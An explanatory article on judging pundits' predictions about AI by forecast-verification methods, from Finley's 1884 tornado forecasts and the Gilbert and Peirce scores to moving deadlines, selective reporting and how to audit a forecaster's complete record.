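# Scoring pundit predictions about AI: why a forecaster who makes contradictory calls cannot be judged by hits alone

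## Why the share of correct predictions does not measure skill

Forecast verification means judging forecasters by comparing their forecasts with what later happened. Meteorologists developed it in the 1880s, and its methods also apply to public predictions about artificial intelligence (AI), such as when machines will match human experts, whether the companies that build them will make a profit, and which jobs will disappear. Most readers cannot check the reasoning behind such predictions, so they rely on the forecaster's past record. A record is a fair guide to future accuracy if it measures skill, but the usual summary of a record, the share of predictions that came true, does not measure skill.

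A forecast, or call, is a statement about something not yet known, made on a known date, that events can show to be right or wrong. "AI will change everything" is not a forecast, because no event could refute it. A hit is a forecast that came true. The hit rate is the number of hits divided by the number of forecasts whose outcome is settled, which excludes any whose deadline has not passed. A pundit here is anyone, whatever their job title, whose public forecasts about AI are cited as a reason to believe the next one, often by the pundits themselves.

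Both optimists and sceptics about AI progress have such records. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the language models behind today's chatbots, introduced new forecasts in *six or seven predictions for ai 2026* by counting sixteen of seventeen "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. The podcast Keen On America promoted hearing what Marcus expected next on the grounds that the earlier warnings had been "eerily accurate". Among the optimists, Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher and lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes human abilities within a few years. Presenting it, Kokotajlo and Lifland describe Kokotajlo as someone "whose previous AI predictions have held up well". The journalist Clara Collier called Kokotajlo's 2021 forecasts "frighteningly accurate". But Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the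 world in 2026*, also took Kokotajlo through the misses, including a chip shortage that did not ease in 2024 and a flood of AI propaganda that mostly failed to arrive.

A forecaster with a high hit rate may be skilled, but the hit rate alone can't show this, because it also depends on how hard the questions were. A forecaster shows skill by beating a baseline, which is a simple rival forecast on the same questions. The baseline could be "no change", a market price or the base rate, which is how often events of a given kind happen. Meteorologists learned to make this comparison from a case involving tornado forecasts.

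### Finley's tornado forecasts

In March 1884 Sergeant John Park Finley of the US Army Signal Corps began an experiment. For each of eighteen districts in the central and eastern United States, generally twice a day, Finley stated whether conditions over the following hours were favourable or unfavourable to tornadoes. In July he published the results for the first three months, treating the two phrases as forecasts of "tornado" and "no tornado". A tornado forecast came true only if the path of a funnel cloud lay clearly inside the district during the stated period. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pooled the published figures into a single table:

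| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Forecast "tornado"** | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| **Forecast "no tornado"** | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| **Total** | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley issued 28 correct tornado warnings and 72 false alarms, missed 23 tornadoes, and correctly forecast "no tornado" 2,680 times. The two kinds of correct forecast add up to 2,708 out of 2,803, or 96.6%.

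Critics found the flaw within weeks. *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification* (Ebert and Milne, 2022) reprints a letter to *Science* of 15 August 1884, signed "G.", whose writer remarked that "an ignoramus in tornado studies can predict no tornadoes for a whole season" and still average 95% or more. In September, Grove Karl Gilbert, a geologist at the US Geological Survey, calculated that a person who forecast "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%. That person would have made 51 errors, compared with Finley's 95.

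The base rate explains the result. Tornadoes occurred on 1.8% of the occasions, so a forecast of "no tornado" was nearly always right, and such forecasts made up about 99% of Finley's correct ones. In his opening paragraphs, which Halbert (2021) reproduces in *Library Series*, Gilbert says the fallacy lies in counting forecasts of a rare event and forecasts of its absence together "as of equal difficulty". He still thought the experiment showed progress.

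He was right about that too. Somebody who issued 100 tornado warnings at random over the same occasions could expect 100 × 51 ÷ 2,803, or about 1.8, to come true. Finley got 28 right, roughly fifteen times as many, so his forecasts contained real information about where and when tornadoes would form. The percentage correct was therefore misleading in two ways. It ranked a skilled forecaster below a rule that had no skill, and it made his forecasts look almost perfect when 72 of the 100 warnings were false alarms.

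Gilbert proposed two replacements. The first leaves out the 2,680 easy successes and divides the correct warnings by the number of occasions when a tornado was either forecast or observed: 28 ÷ (28 + 72 + 23) = 0.228. Gilbert saw that this figure would still vary with how common the event was, so the second subtracts the 1.8 warnings expected to be correct by chance from both the numerator and the denominator: (28 − 1.8) ÷ (123 − 1.8) = 0.216.

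Charles Sanders Peirce, the logician and philosopher, published a different answer in *Science* that November. He treated a forecaster as infallible on some fraction of occasions and guessing at random on the rest. Such a forecaster predicts that fraction of the tornadoes that occur, plus some of the others by luck. When no tornado occurs, the forecaster predicts one only by guessing wrong, which happens at the same rate as the lucky guesses. Subtracting the share of quiet occasions with a false alarm from the share of tornadoes forecast therefore cancels the guesses and leaves the infallible fraction. Finley forecast 28 of the 51 tornadoes (0.549) and raised a false alarm on 72 of the 2,752 quiet occasions (0.026), so Peirce's method gives him a score of 0.523.

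| Measure | Finley | "Never a tornado" |
|---|---|---|
| Share of forecasts correct | 96.6% | 98.2% |
| Gilbert's ratio, chance removed | 0.216 | 0 |
| Peirce's score | 0.523 | 0 |

Gilbert's and Peirce's scores differ widely because they treat false alarms differently. Gilbert's score compares the 72 false alarms with the 28 correct warnings, so they lower it a lot. Peirce's divides them by the 2,752 occasions without a tornado, so they barely lower it. Specialists still argue about which score is better. Ebert and Milne hold that Peirce's is the only adequate one for events that are both rare and severe. In 1893, the German climatologist Wladimir Köppen doubted that any single number could express the worth of a set of predictions. But both scores give zero to someone who always says "no tornado", and that is what matters for judging pundits.

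Murphy describes the exchange as the first substantive discussion of how to verify forecasts, and several contributors stated principles that also apply far outside meteorology. H. H. Clayton, who verified forecasts made at an observatory in Massachusetts, argued in 1889 that everyone should know their local climate, and that forecasts have value only when they are more accurate than predictions based on that knowledge. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle blamed Finley's error on averaging success rates over "heterogeneous classes of predictions", a phrase that also describes most lists of predictions about AI.

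Many meteorologists use "hit" only for a correct warning and "hit rate" for the share of actual events that were forecast. *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill* (Stephenson, 2000) follows this usage, under which Finley's hit rate is 28 out of 51, or 55%. His hit rate is 96.6% under the everyday definition given earlier, which counts every forecast that comes true as a hit. Anyone comparing published hit rates first has to check which definition each writer used.

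### Easy calls about AI

Some forecasts about AI are like predicting "no tornado". The count of sixteen out of seventeen comes from a list that Marcus published in advance in *25 AI Predictions for 2025*. About half of the seventeen predict that something will go on as before: hallucinations (false statements that a chatbot presents as fact) and copyright lawsuits will continue, and the United States will still have very little regulation protecting consumers from generative AI. Anyone who expected no change in these matters would have made the same predictions.

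The list still has some value. Its first entry, that artificial general intelligence would not arrive in 2025, contradicted Elon Musk's public guess that AI smarter than any single human would probably arrive around the end of that year. Predicting no change is bolder when prominent people are predicting upheaval. Marcus also sorted the forecasts by confidence beforehand, and the famous count of sixteen correct out of seventeen excludes the eight in the medium and low groups. But that count does not show how much of the success a simple rule of "things stay as they are" would have matched. Finding out would require applying that rule to the same seventeen questions.

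Researchers now routinely make this kind of comparison when they test AI systems as forecasters. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) asked six language models released between September 2024 and December 2025 to give probabilities for 3,000 settled yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on events. The models could not search the internet. The baseline gave every question the same probability, which was the share of all the questions that had resolved "yes". On questions that resolved from the end of June 2025 onward, the baseline had a Brier score (the average squared gap between probability and outcome, where lower is better) of 0.216. Four models from Anthropic's Claude family scored between 0.183 and 0.192, a small but real improvement. The smallest model scored 0.234, which was worse than the baseline.

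The comparison sets a slightly harsh standard for the models, since nobody knows in advance what share of a batch of questions will end in "yes". Clayton had raised the same problem about tornado and rain forecasts, and recommended taking the base rate from earlier years. Still, readers need the 0.216 figure to judge whether 0.19 is impressive.

### A sample ledger

This example is invented to make the arithmetic easy to follow. A pundit publishes ten forecasts about AI at the start of a calendar year, each with a probability attached. The last column shows the outcomes at the end of the year.

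| No. | Forecast for the year (invented) | Stated probability | Came true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI shares end the year at least 30% lower | 0.8 | No |
| 2 | AI shares end the year higher | 0.7 | Yes |
| 3 | A leading lab releases a new flagship model | 0.9 | Yes |
| 4 | Chatbots still make factual errors | 0.9 | Yes |
| 5 | A major AI company goes bankrupt | 0.6 | No |
| 6 | Benchmark progress stalls | 0.7 | No |
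| 7 | A named benchmark threshold is passed | 0.6 | Yes |
| 8 | A national AI law passes | 0.6 | No |
| 9 | A large copyright suit settles | 0.6 | Yes |
| 10 | Robotaxis open in a named city | 0.7 | Yes |

An interviewer could truthfully credit this forecaster with "six correct predictions" about AI. The same description would fit someone who had made six predictions or six hundred, because it leaves out the total number of predictions.

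"60% correct" is the hit rate, six hits out of ten settled forecasts. It is less misleading than a count of hits alone, but it shares the defect of Finley's score, which is that easy forecasts raise it. Forecasts 3 and 4 needed no knowledge of AI beyond the previous year's news. Without them the record is four out of eight, the result expected from coin flips. Coin flips are also the wrong baseline, because large bankruptcies and new national laws happen in fewer than half of all years. The hit rate also ignores the stated probabilities, so the crash that the pundit called 80% likely and the bankruptcy called 60% likely each count as one miss. Li and colleagues give the example of two forecasters who put an event at 0.55 and 0.95. Their forecasts become identical when reduced to yes or no, though one forecaster was far more committed.

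A hostile critic could also truthfully say that the pundit "predicted both a crash and a rise". The pundit rated forecasts 1 and 2 each more likely than not, although they cannot both happen. An admirer can quote forecast 2 after the market rises, and could have quoted forecast 1 if it had collapsed. This contradiction does not show up in the count or percentage of hits.

The ledger has a further weakness, and it is one that Finley's experiment avoided. Finley had to state something for every district in every period, so the 23 missed tornadoes are there in the table for anyone to count. Pundits choose their own subjects. If the biggest AI event of the invented year was one the pundit never mentioned, no row records the omission, and the box for missed events stays empty however much the pundit failed to foresee. Gilbert's and Peirce's formulas need that box, so an auditor cannot simply apply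 them to a list of published predictions. What an auditor can do is set each call beside a rival forecast on the same question, once the list itself is complete and its wording is clear. In order, the work is to:

1. Collect every forecast the person made in a fixed period, whether or not anyone remembers it.
2. Write resolution criteria for each one: a rule, with a deadline and a source, that decides whether it came true.
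3. Apply the rule and record the outcome, including "not yet settled".
4. Score the stated probabilities as well as the hits.
5. Mark the forecasts that contradict one another.
6. Compare the scores with a baseline on the same questions, and allow for luck.
7. Publish the whole record with the misses in it.

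## How many predictions, moving deadlines and selective memory produce hits

The list of forecasts has to be complete because a person with no insight into AI can still collect an impressive set of hits by making many predictions, repeating one until it comes true, or letting people see only the successes. Audiences add to the effect when they wait until something dramatic has happened to ask who was right.

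### Making many predictions

Suppose a pundit makes n forecasts with independent outcomes, each with probability p of coming true by luck. Each forecast fails with probability 1 − p, so all of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one hit is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For twenty forecasts with a 5% chance each, that is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

| Forecasts made, each with a 5% chance | Chance of at least one hit | Expected number of hits |
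|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.5 |
| 20 | 64% | 1 |
| 50 | 92% | 2.5 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 5 |

The expected hit rate is 5% in every row. Making more forecasts doesn't improve accuracy, but it makes the pundit more likely to have a success to point to. A correct forecast that had only a 5% chance of coming true is the kind that makes a reputation, because hardly anyone else will have predicted the same thing.

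Real forecasts about AI are seldom independent. Someone who predicts a fall in AI shares, a bankruptcy and a wave of cancelled data centres is making three forecasts that depend largely on one downturn. The chance of at least one hit is then lower than the formula gives, but the hits tend to arrive together, which looks more impressive than one at a time. Forecasts that exclude one another raise the chance of at least one hit. Twenty such forecasts at 5% each, covering every possible outcome between them, are certain to produce exactly one hit. The pundit in the sample ledger did this on a smaller scale by predicting both a fall and a rise in AI shares.

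A large enough crowd can also supply a hit for almost any event. HN Predictions' *The Ledger*, a website updated in late November 2026, collects forecasts from Hacker News, a discussion forum popular with programmers. It has graded 5,807 of its 14,035 forecasts, and 41% of those graded came true without qualification. Its front page sets recent news beside matching forecasts under the label "Predicted it". It pairs the news of 21 November that Bitcoin had fallen below $60,000 with a comment from the previous December, "Bitcoin will crash in 2026." It pairs Anthropic's stock-market listing with a forecast made one week earlier. The site also publishes its totals of failed forecasts, which few pundits do, but anyone who read only the front page would overestimate the forum's accuracy.

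### Moving the deadline

Suppose the pundit in the sample ledger renews forecast 1, that AI shares will end the year at least 30% lower, every January for ten years. Suppose the true chance of such a fall is 10% each year, whatever happened in earlier years. The same formula gives a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) that the forecast comes true at least once in ten years, and an 88% chance in twenty.

The expected record over ten years is one hit and nine misses. That hit rate of 10% equals the base rate, so the pundit has shown no skill. But in the year of the fall, a journalist can truthfully report that the pundit predicted it in January.

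In 1966 the economist Paul Samuelson joked that declines in US share prices had correctly predicted nine of the last five American recessions. Hot Air's *Are we better at predicting recessions or the weather?* (2019) quotes the joke from an article by the historian Niall Ferguson, who knew of economists with an even worse record. They forecast a crisis every year and were right about one year in ten, which is almost the same as in the example above.

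Self-driving cars are a well-documented case in AI. For more than a decade, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has given dates by which the company's cars would drive themselves without human supervision.

| Date | Musk's forecast | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | "complete autonomy in approximately two years" | 2017 |
| November 2018 | "I think we'll get to full self-driving next year" | 2019 |
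| April 2019 | "next year for sure, we'll have over a million robotaxis on the road" | 2020 |
| July 2020 | "basic functionality for level five autonomy complete this year" | 2020 |
| January 2021 | "highly confident the car will drive itself" more reliably than a human | 2021 |
| April 2022 | Driving at or above the human level: "I think we will achieve that this year" | 2022 |
| May 2023 | Full autonomy looks like it is "gonna happen this year" | 2023 |
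| October 2024 | "fully autonomous, unsupervised FSD in Texas and California next year" | 2025 |

"Level five" is the top of the engineering scale for automation and means a car that never needs a human driver. FSD stands for Full Self-Driving, Tesla's software. None of the eight forecasts came true by its deadline. Tesla opened a ride-hailing service in Austin in June 2025, at first with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat. By November 2026 it was running driverless cars in eight cities in Texas and Florida, but private owners still had to supervise the version of the software they could buy.

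Some Teslas now drive themselves, as Musk said they would, but this is poor evidence that he knew when it would happen. The chance of a stock-market crash may be about the same every year, whereas the chance that engineers finish a project usually rises as they work on it. If a machine is possible at all, a person who forecasts it every year is almost certain to be right eventually. The date was the main thing that distinguished Musk's forecasts from those of anyone who expected self-driving cars at some point, so a fair count treats each dated statement as a separate forecast. These eight forecasts are not a fair sample of Musk's record, since they were chosen to show a deadline moving. In June 2025, for example, he said that a car would drive itself from the factory to a customer's house that month, and one did.

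Distant deadlines also inflate hit rates, because a forecast that something will happen by the end of 2029 can come true on any day before then but usually cannot fail until the deadline passes. HN Predictions lists 4,045 forecasts whose period ends in 2029. So far it has marked 162 as true and 7 as false, a hit rate of 96%. The other 3,876 are still open, and their hit rate will probably be much lower.

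### Showing only the hits

A well-known mailing fraud produces a perfect record without knowledge or luck. A swindler writes to 1,024 people about the price of a share, telling half that it will rise next week and half that it will fall. Whatever happens, 512 people have received a correct forecast. The swindler drops the others and writes to these 512, splitting the predictions in the same way. Each round halves the number of people who have seen only correct forecasts, until one remains after the tenth letter. The swindler then offers to sell that person the eleventh forecast.

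The last recipient might reason that somebody guessing at random would get ten in a row right only once in 1,024 attempts. That is correct, but the swindler made 1,024 attempts. The scheme took 2,046 letters, of which 1,023 were right and 1,023 wrong, a hit rate of 50%. The wrong letters are divided among the 1,023 disappointed recipients, one each, so together they have all the evidence against the swindler, but each has only a small part of it.

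The same thing can happen without a swindler. If 1,024 pundits each answered ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, the chance that at least one would get all ten right is 1 − (1 − 1/1,024)¹⁰²⁴, or 63%. In *What We Can Learn from Paul the Octopus*, the journalist Dan Gardner applies this reasoning to an octopus that became famous for correctly picking the winners of eight football matches. A coin-tosser has a 1 in 256 chance of doing that, and millions of people were making predictions about the same World Cup, so some of them were bound to get every match right. Gardner also mentions Bill Miller, a fund manager who beat the S&P 500 share index fifteen years in a row. A coin-tosser would have a 1 in 32,768 chance of doing that, and how much credit Miller deserves depends partly on how many other managers were trying.

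Four years after the octopus, a Twitter account also produced apparent hits, by deleting its wrong forecasts. Germany beat Argentina 1–0 in the World Cup final of 13 July 2014, with a goal by Mario Götze in the 113th minute, in the second half of extra time. DNA's *Suspicious Twitter account predicts exact outcome of Argentina Germany final* reported that the account, @FifNdhs, had posted its forecasts 17 hours before the match. It had correctly predicted the score, that Germany would win in extra time, that Götze would score and that there would be a goal in the second half of extra time. It presented these forecasts as proof that FIFA, football's governing body, was corrupt. According to *Did a Twitter Account Really Predicted the Outcome of the 2014 FIFA* (2014), people shared each post at least 50,000 times, and the one about Götze 74,000 times.

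The account had in fact posted nearly every possible outcome and then deleted those that did not happen. Sports Illustrated's *The Twitter account saying FIFA fixed the World Cup is a fraud* (2014) explains that the account's owner posts the guesses while the account is locked, so strangers cannot see them, then deletes the wrong ones after the match and unlocks it. A screenshot taken before the deletions exposed the trick.

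It takes surprisingly few posts to cover the likely outcomes of a match. Suppose, with invented but plausible numbers, that there are 15 likely scores, 6 ways for the match to end, 28 possible scorers and 4 periods in which the deciding goal could come. Covering them all takes 15 + 6 + 28 + 4 = 53 posts. A reader who sees only the four correct posts that remain, and thinks of them as independent guesses, multiplies these numbers instead of adding them. That gives 15 × 6 × 28 × 4 = 10,080, so the forecasts seem to have had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of all being right. The multiplication is also wrong because the four events are not independent. For example, a German win in extra time makes a goal in the second half of extra time much more likely.

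The statistician Thomas Lumley (2014), in *Multiple testing, evidence, and football*, noted that none of the four events was improbable on its own. He added that a Twitter post proves that someone made a prediction, but "it can't prove you didn't also make a different one". He therefore considered a post good evidence only if many people had shared it before the event, or if a single post described something wildly improbable. For example, the account would have deserved attention if it had predicted Germany's 7–1 defeat of Brazil in the semi-final.

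Lumley's test is useful for AI pundits too. A forecast that thousands of people read and argued about at the time is hard to disown later. An old post that its author brings up after the event is much weaker evidence, even if nobody has deleted anything, because the author may have written fifty others and not mentioned them.

### Judging forecasters only after dramatic events

An audience can select the hits itself. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, journalists looked for economists who had predicted it and treated them as unusually good forecasters. After the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, killed 309 people, a court sentenced six scientists and a government official to six years in prison for failing to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld a reduced sentence for the official. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues,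 2015) uses both cases to show that the public tends to examine forecasts only after a disaster. The paper argues that "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy" under these conditions. Honest forecasters then face the dilemma of the title, because accurate forecasts can damage their reputation.

A rival to Finley who forecast a tornado every time would have caught all 51 tornadoes in his table, while Finley caught 28. If newspapers looked only at the days with tornadoes, the rival would score 100% and Finley 55%. But over all 2,803 occasions, the rival would have been right 1.8% of the time.

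Lerch and colleagues show that the problem also affects forecasts of quantities, such as inflation or growth. They simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a part that a good forecaster could know in advance and a larger part that nobody could know. The outcomes averaged zero, and about 5% were above 1.64. The "perfect" forecaster stated the knowable part exactly. Another always forecast zero. The "extremist" also knew the knowable part but added 2.5 to it every time.

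| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always zero | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist was by far the worst forecaster over all outcomes but the best on the highest ones. This is because very high outcomes occur mostly when the unknowable part happens to be large, and the extremist's constant error partly offsets it. When the outcome is 2, for instance, the knowable part averages only a third of that, or 0.67. The perfect forecast is therefore 1.33 too low on average, while the extremist's forecast averages 3.17, which is 1.17 too high.

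In the simulations, the effect disappeared when the knowable part made up most of the outcome, because the better forecaster was then also better at predicting extreme outcomes. Share prices and bankruptcies are probably harder to predict, so pundits who predict an AI crash are likely to benefit from the effect.

The remedy is to sort the cases by what the forecaster said rather than by what happened. An auditor should take every time a pundit warned of a crash and count how many crashes followed. For Finley that gives 28 tornadoes from 100 warnings, and for the rival who always warned, 51 from 2,803. It is easy to work backwards from the outcome instead. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday and only then asks whether its forecasts had foreseen the demand. Nobody checks the forecast unless something extreme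 happens, so the forecaster faces no penalty for exaggerating.

#### Denrell and Fang's study of economists

In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), Denrell and Fang tested whether people who correctly predict extreme events also forecast well in general. They used laboratory experiments and forecasts that professional economists had given to *The Wall Street Journal*. FT Alphaville's *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (2011) reproduces a description of the design. About 50 economists regularly forecast figures such as output, unemployment and inflation, and the study covered July 2002 to July 2005. An outcome was extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the economists' average prediction. Denrell and Fang compared how often each economist had correctly predicted such outcomes with that economist's accuracy over all forecasts.

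The economists who did better on extreme outcomes did worse overall. The analyst with the most correct extreme forecasts, six, had the worst overall record. Denrell (2013) reports in *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* that this analyst's forecasts missed the actual figures by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others. Denrell also describes Sung Won Sohn, one of the few who predicted a high inflation figure. Sohn attributed the call to a visit to a Californian clothing maker that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two previous rounds, Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

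The explanation is similar to the one for the extremist in the simulation. Extreme outcomes are rare, so a forecaster who weighs all available information will seldom predict one. In NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, Fang says forecasters who "overreact to signals" predict extremes more often. They therefore correctly predict more of them, but are wrong by a wide margin the rest of the time.

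The speculator Victor Niederhoffer, writing on the website Daily Speculations, objected that Denrell and Fang's study used very little data, only three years, and that its measure of success would produce the result by itself. That result was a correlation of 0.53 between an economist's success with extreme outcomes and his or her average error. Niederhoffer is partly right about the measure, since making many extreme forecasts tends to raise both numbers. But Denrell and Fang give the same explanation, and it is why a correct extreme call is weak evidence of skill. The short period is a more serious limitation. It contained no financial crisis, so the study can't show whether the people who called the crash of 2008 were better or worse forecasters than their colleagues. The study also doesn't show that every bold forecaster is a bad one, but it does give a reason to check the rest of a forecaster's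 record before trusting them because of one spectacular call.

### When a rare hit is worth many false alarms

Defenders of people who often warn of disaster can reasonably reply that a smoke alarm that sometimes goes off over burnt toast is still worth having. Whether this reply succeeds depends on how much harm comes from false alarms and from ignored warnings. Let a be the loss from acting on a warning when nothing happens, and m the extra loss from ignoring a warning when the disaster does come. If a share p of the warnings are correct, acting on them is better than ignoring them when p × m is greater than (1 − p) × a. Equivalently, m/a must be greater than (1 − p)/p, the number of false alarms for each correct warning.

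A pundit who forecasts a crash every year and is right 10% of the time gives nine false alarms for each hit. Suppose an investor who sells AI shares every January gives up a gain of 8% in an ordinary year and avoids a loss of 30% in a crash. Missing a crash then costs 3.75 times as much as a false alarm. It would have to cost more than nine times as much for selling every year to be worthwhile, so the investor would do better to ignore the pundit. Now suppose a company relies on one AI supplier with the same 10% yearly chance of failing. A backup costs $10,000 a year, and being caught without one would cost an extra $500,000, or 50 times as much. Buying the backup every year is therefore sensible, even though the company usually won't need it.

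But neither of them learned anything from the pundit. Someone who warns every year gives the same advice whether or not a disaster is coming, and someone who knew only the 10% base rate would have made the same two decisions. A warning is useful when it changes what somebody should do, so the forecaster must warn more often before disasters than at other times.

Finley's warnings pass this test. He gave 28 correct warnings and 72 false alarms, or about 2.6 false alarms for each correct warning. When he forecast no tornado, he was right 2,680 times and wrong 23 times, or about 117 to 1. His forecasts would therefore have helped anyone for whom a missed tornado was between 2.6 and 117 times as bad as a false alarm, because sheltering only when he warned would have been better than always sheltering or never sheltering. The rival who always forecast a tornado could not improve on always sheltering,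 because following his forecasts would mean doing exactly that.

Denrell's interviewer noted that one hit in the stock market can bring huge gains. Denrell agreed, but said that anyone who kept relying heavily on whoever made it would probably not gain overall.

Another defence is that a wrong warning can still teach people something. FT Alphaville quotes the journalist Henry Blodget defending the analyst Meredith Whitney, who had predicted widespread defaults by American towns and cities. Blodget argued that, whether or not the defaults came, the whole country now knew about the holes in local budgets. That may well be true, and it is a good reason to read Whitney's analysis. But people usually want a track record to help them decide whether to believe a forecaster's next prediction, and Blodget's argument doesn't help with that.

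A pundit who thinks a disaster is unlikely but worth preparing for can say so: "There is a 10% chance that AI shares will crash this year, and you should be able to survive it." A year without a crash would not refute that warning, but it would make the unqualified forecast "AI shares will crash this year" a miss.

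## Collecting every forecast the person made

Calculating a hit rate requires a complete list of the pundit's forecasts, including those the pundit no longer mentions. No pundit supplies that list, so the auditor has to build it, and a careless auditor can distort the record as badly as a boastful pundit. Researchers in finance have measured how much better a record looks when the failures are missing.

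### How much hidden failures can add

Some investment companies start several mutual funds privately, run them for a trial period and then open some of them to the public, a practice called incubation. *Mutual Fund Incubation* (Evans, 2010) found that incubated funds beat other funds by 3.5% during the trial, after adjusting for risk. Once opened to the public, they also attracted more money, but their performance advantage disappeared.

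*Watch out for fairy tale returns*, an article from the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, describes a firm that incubated about a dozen funds. One returned 30%, which the firm publicised heavily. Investors put more than $2 billion into it, but its performance after opening was mediocre. Luck alone can produce such a return. If the managers of twelve funds have no skill, and the funds' returns follow a bell curve that averages 8% with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15 percentage points, the best of the twelve will return about 32% on average.

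Luck may not explain the whole effect. *Star Creation*, a law review article on incubation, points out that some companies subsidise their private funds and stop once the public has invested. Shirley and Stark (2016), in *Why Do Fund Families Release Underperforming Incubated Mutual Funds?*, found that companies also released many funds that had done badly in private, often of a type that attracts large sums anyway. The average incubated fund still had an advantage of up to 3.41% a year, so even partial selection improved the average a good deal.

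Evans also found that leaving out small funds did not remove the bias, but filtering by a fund's age did, as did filtering by the date it received its ticker, the symbol that identifies it to investors. Both filters deal with early results from before the public could watch the fund. An auditor can treat pundits similarly by counting only forecasts that were public at the time and starting from a date chosen without looking at the results.

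### Choosing the period and the sources

The auditor should write down which period and sources the audit will cover before reading anything. A pundit who forecasts a crash every year would get a perfect score if the audit covered only the year of a crash. A period of a year or two takes little time to cover, but it may contain only a boom, when every optimist looks good. A longer period means more reading and more dead links. It also helps to end the period early enough that most of the forecasts' deadlines have passed.

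The sources can include books, newsletters, social media posts, interviews and testimony to legislatures. People tend to be more careful in a book or a hearing than on a podcast, so an audit of books alone favours a pundit who writes cautiously and talks boldly. Including podcasts means searching hours of recordings and checking who said what.

If there is too much to read, the auditor can pick posts and interviews at random and read each one in full. A random sample of 100 forecasts from a much longer list gives a hit rate within about ten percentage points of the full list's rate 95% of the time. The margin is wider when many of the forecasts come from the same few posts, because those forecasts tend to succeed or fail together.

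Sampling is much worse at finding contradictions. If a pundit predicted a crash in one newsletter and a boom in another, an auditor who reads a random fifth of the newsletters has only about a 1 in 25 chance of reading both. An auditor who suspects that a pundit has predicted both sides of a question therefore needs to read at least everything the pundit wrote on that question.

### Deciding what counts as a forecast

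Jonny Spicer, who works at the organisation Sage, has posted detailed rules on GitHub for a language model to follow when deciding which statements to include. A statement qualifies if it makes a forecast about AI or its effects rather than describing the present, is specific enough to prove true or false, has some time frame and does not repeat an earlier entry. "AI will continue to improve" is too vague to qualify, and "AI development should be regulated" is an opinion. The model must also look for forecasts that are easy to overlook, such as "X won't happen until Y" and predictions made while discussing what AI cannot do.

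These rules are harder to apply than they look. One of Spicer's own examples of a valid forecast, that current methods will not be enough for full self-driving without far more data, has no date. Strict rules also reward vagueness. A pundit who makes five dated forecasts and fifty vague ones will appear in the audit to have made only five. It is fairer to keep the vague ones on the list, mark them as impossible to score, and publish how many there are.

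The auditor also has to decide how to count a sentence that makes several predictions. *The National Law Review* published 65 expert predictions about AI and law for 2025, which a university team split into 141, according to the Predictions Observatory's *Predictions Ranking Methodology*. Splitting usually raises the hit rate, because a compound forecast comes true only if every part does. A forecast with three independent parts, each with a 50% chance, has a 12.5% chance of coming true, while the parts counted separately have an expected hit rate of 50%. Splitting gives more detail but also more weight to people who write long sentences. An auditor comparing two pundits must use the same rule for both.

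### Storing the evidence and merging repeats

For each forecast, the auditor should store the exact wording, the date, a link and an archived copy of the page. Paraphrases tend to drop the "probably" or "if" that later decides whether the forecast came true. The archived copy preserves the forecast if the page is later edited or deleted. If a post was deleted before anyone saved it, but a reply or screenshot shows that it existed, the auditor should record the deletion and the evidence. If a post was edited, the auditor should keep both versions. Pundits can make this work unnecessary by registering their forecasts in advance, but few have done so.

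The auditor should normally count a claim repeated with the same deadline only once, preferably using the earliest version, because the question was hardest then. A claim repeated with a new deadline is a new forecast, as with Elon Musk's promises about self-driving cars. Merging repeated claims loses information, such as how insistently the pundit made the claim and whether the stated probability changed, so the entry should list every date on which the claim appeared.

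The sample ledger shows how much these decisions matter. Suppose its pundit wrote a monthly newsletter and put one of the ten forecasts in all twelve issues.

| What the auditor counts | Hits | Settled forecasts | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten forecasts, once each | 6 | 10 | 60% |
| All ten, with the market crash counted twelve times | 6 | 21 | 29% |
| All ten, with the new flagship model counted twelve times | 17 | 21 | 81% |
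| Forecasts 1, 5, 6, 8 and 10 only | 1 | 5 | 20% |
| Forecasts 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9 only | 5 | 5 | 100% |

Every row describes the same pundit in the same year, and no row contains a false statement. The last two rows differ only in which five forecasts the auditor chose to write down.

### When the auditor chooses the forecasts

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is a public scorecard with good records. Its entries give the wording of each forecast, links to the evidence, archived copies and a dated history of changes to the verdict. But its makers say that they log the "loudest" public predictions about AI, and in the issue of 15 August 2026 there were only twelve. Five had been settled, and one of those was a hit:

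- Hit: Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning about AI, on an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.
- Missed: the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, on deep learning outperforming radiologists within five years of 2016.
- Missed: Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on AI writing 90% of code.
- Missed: Elon Musk, on AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
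- Missed: Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on AI agents joining the workforce in 2025.

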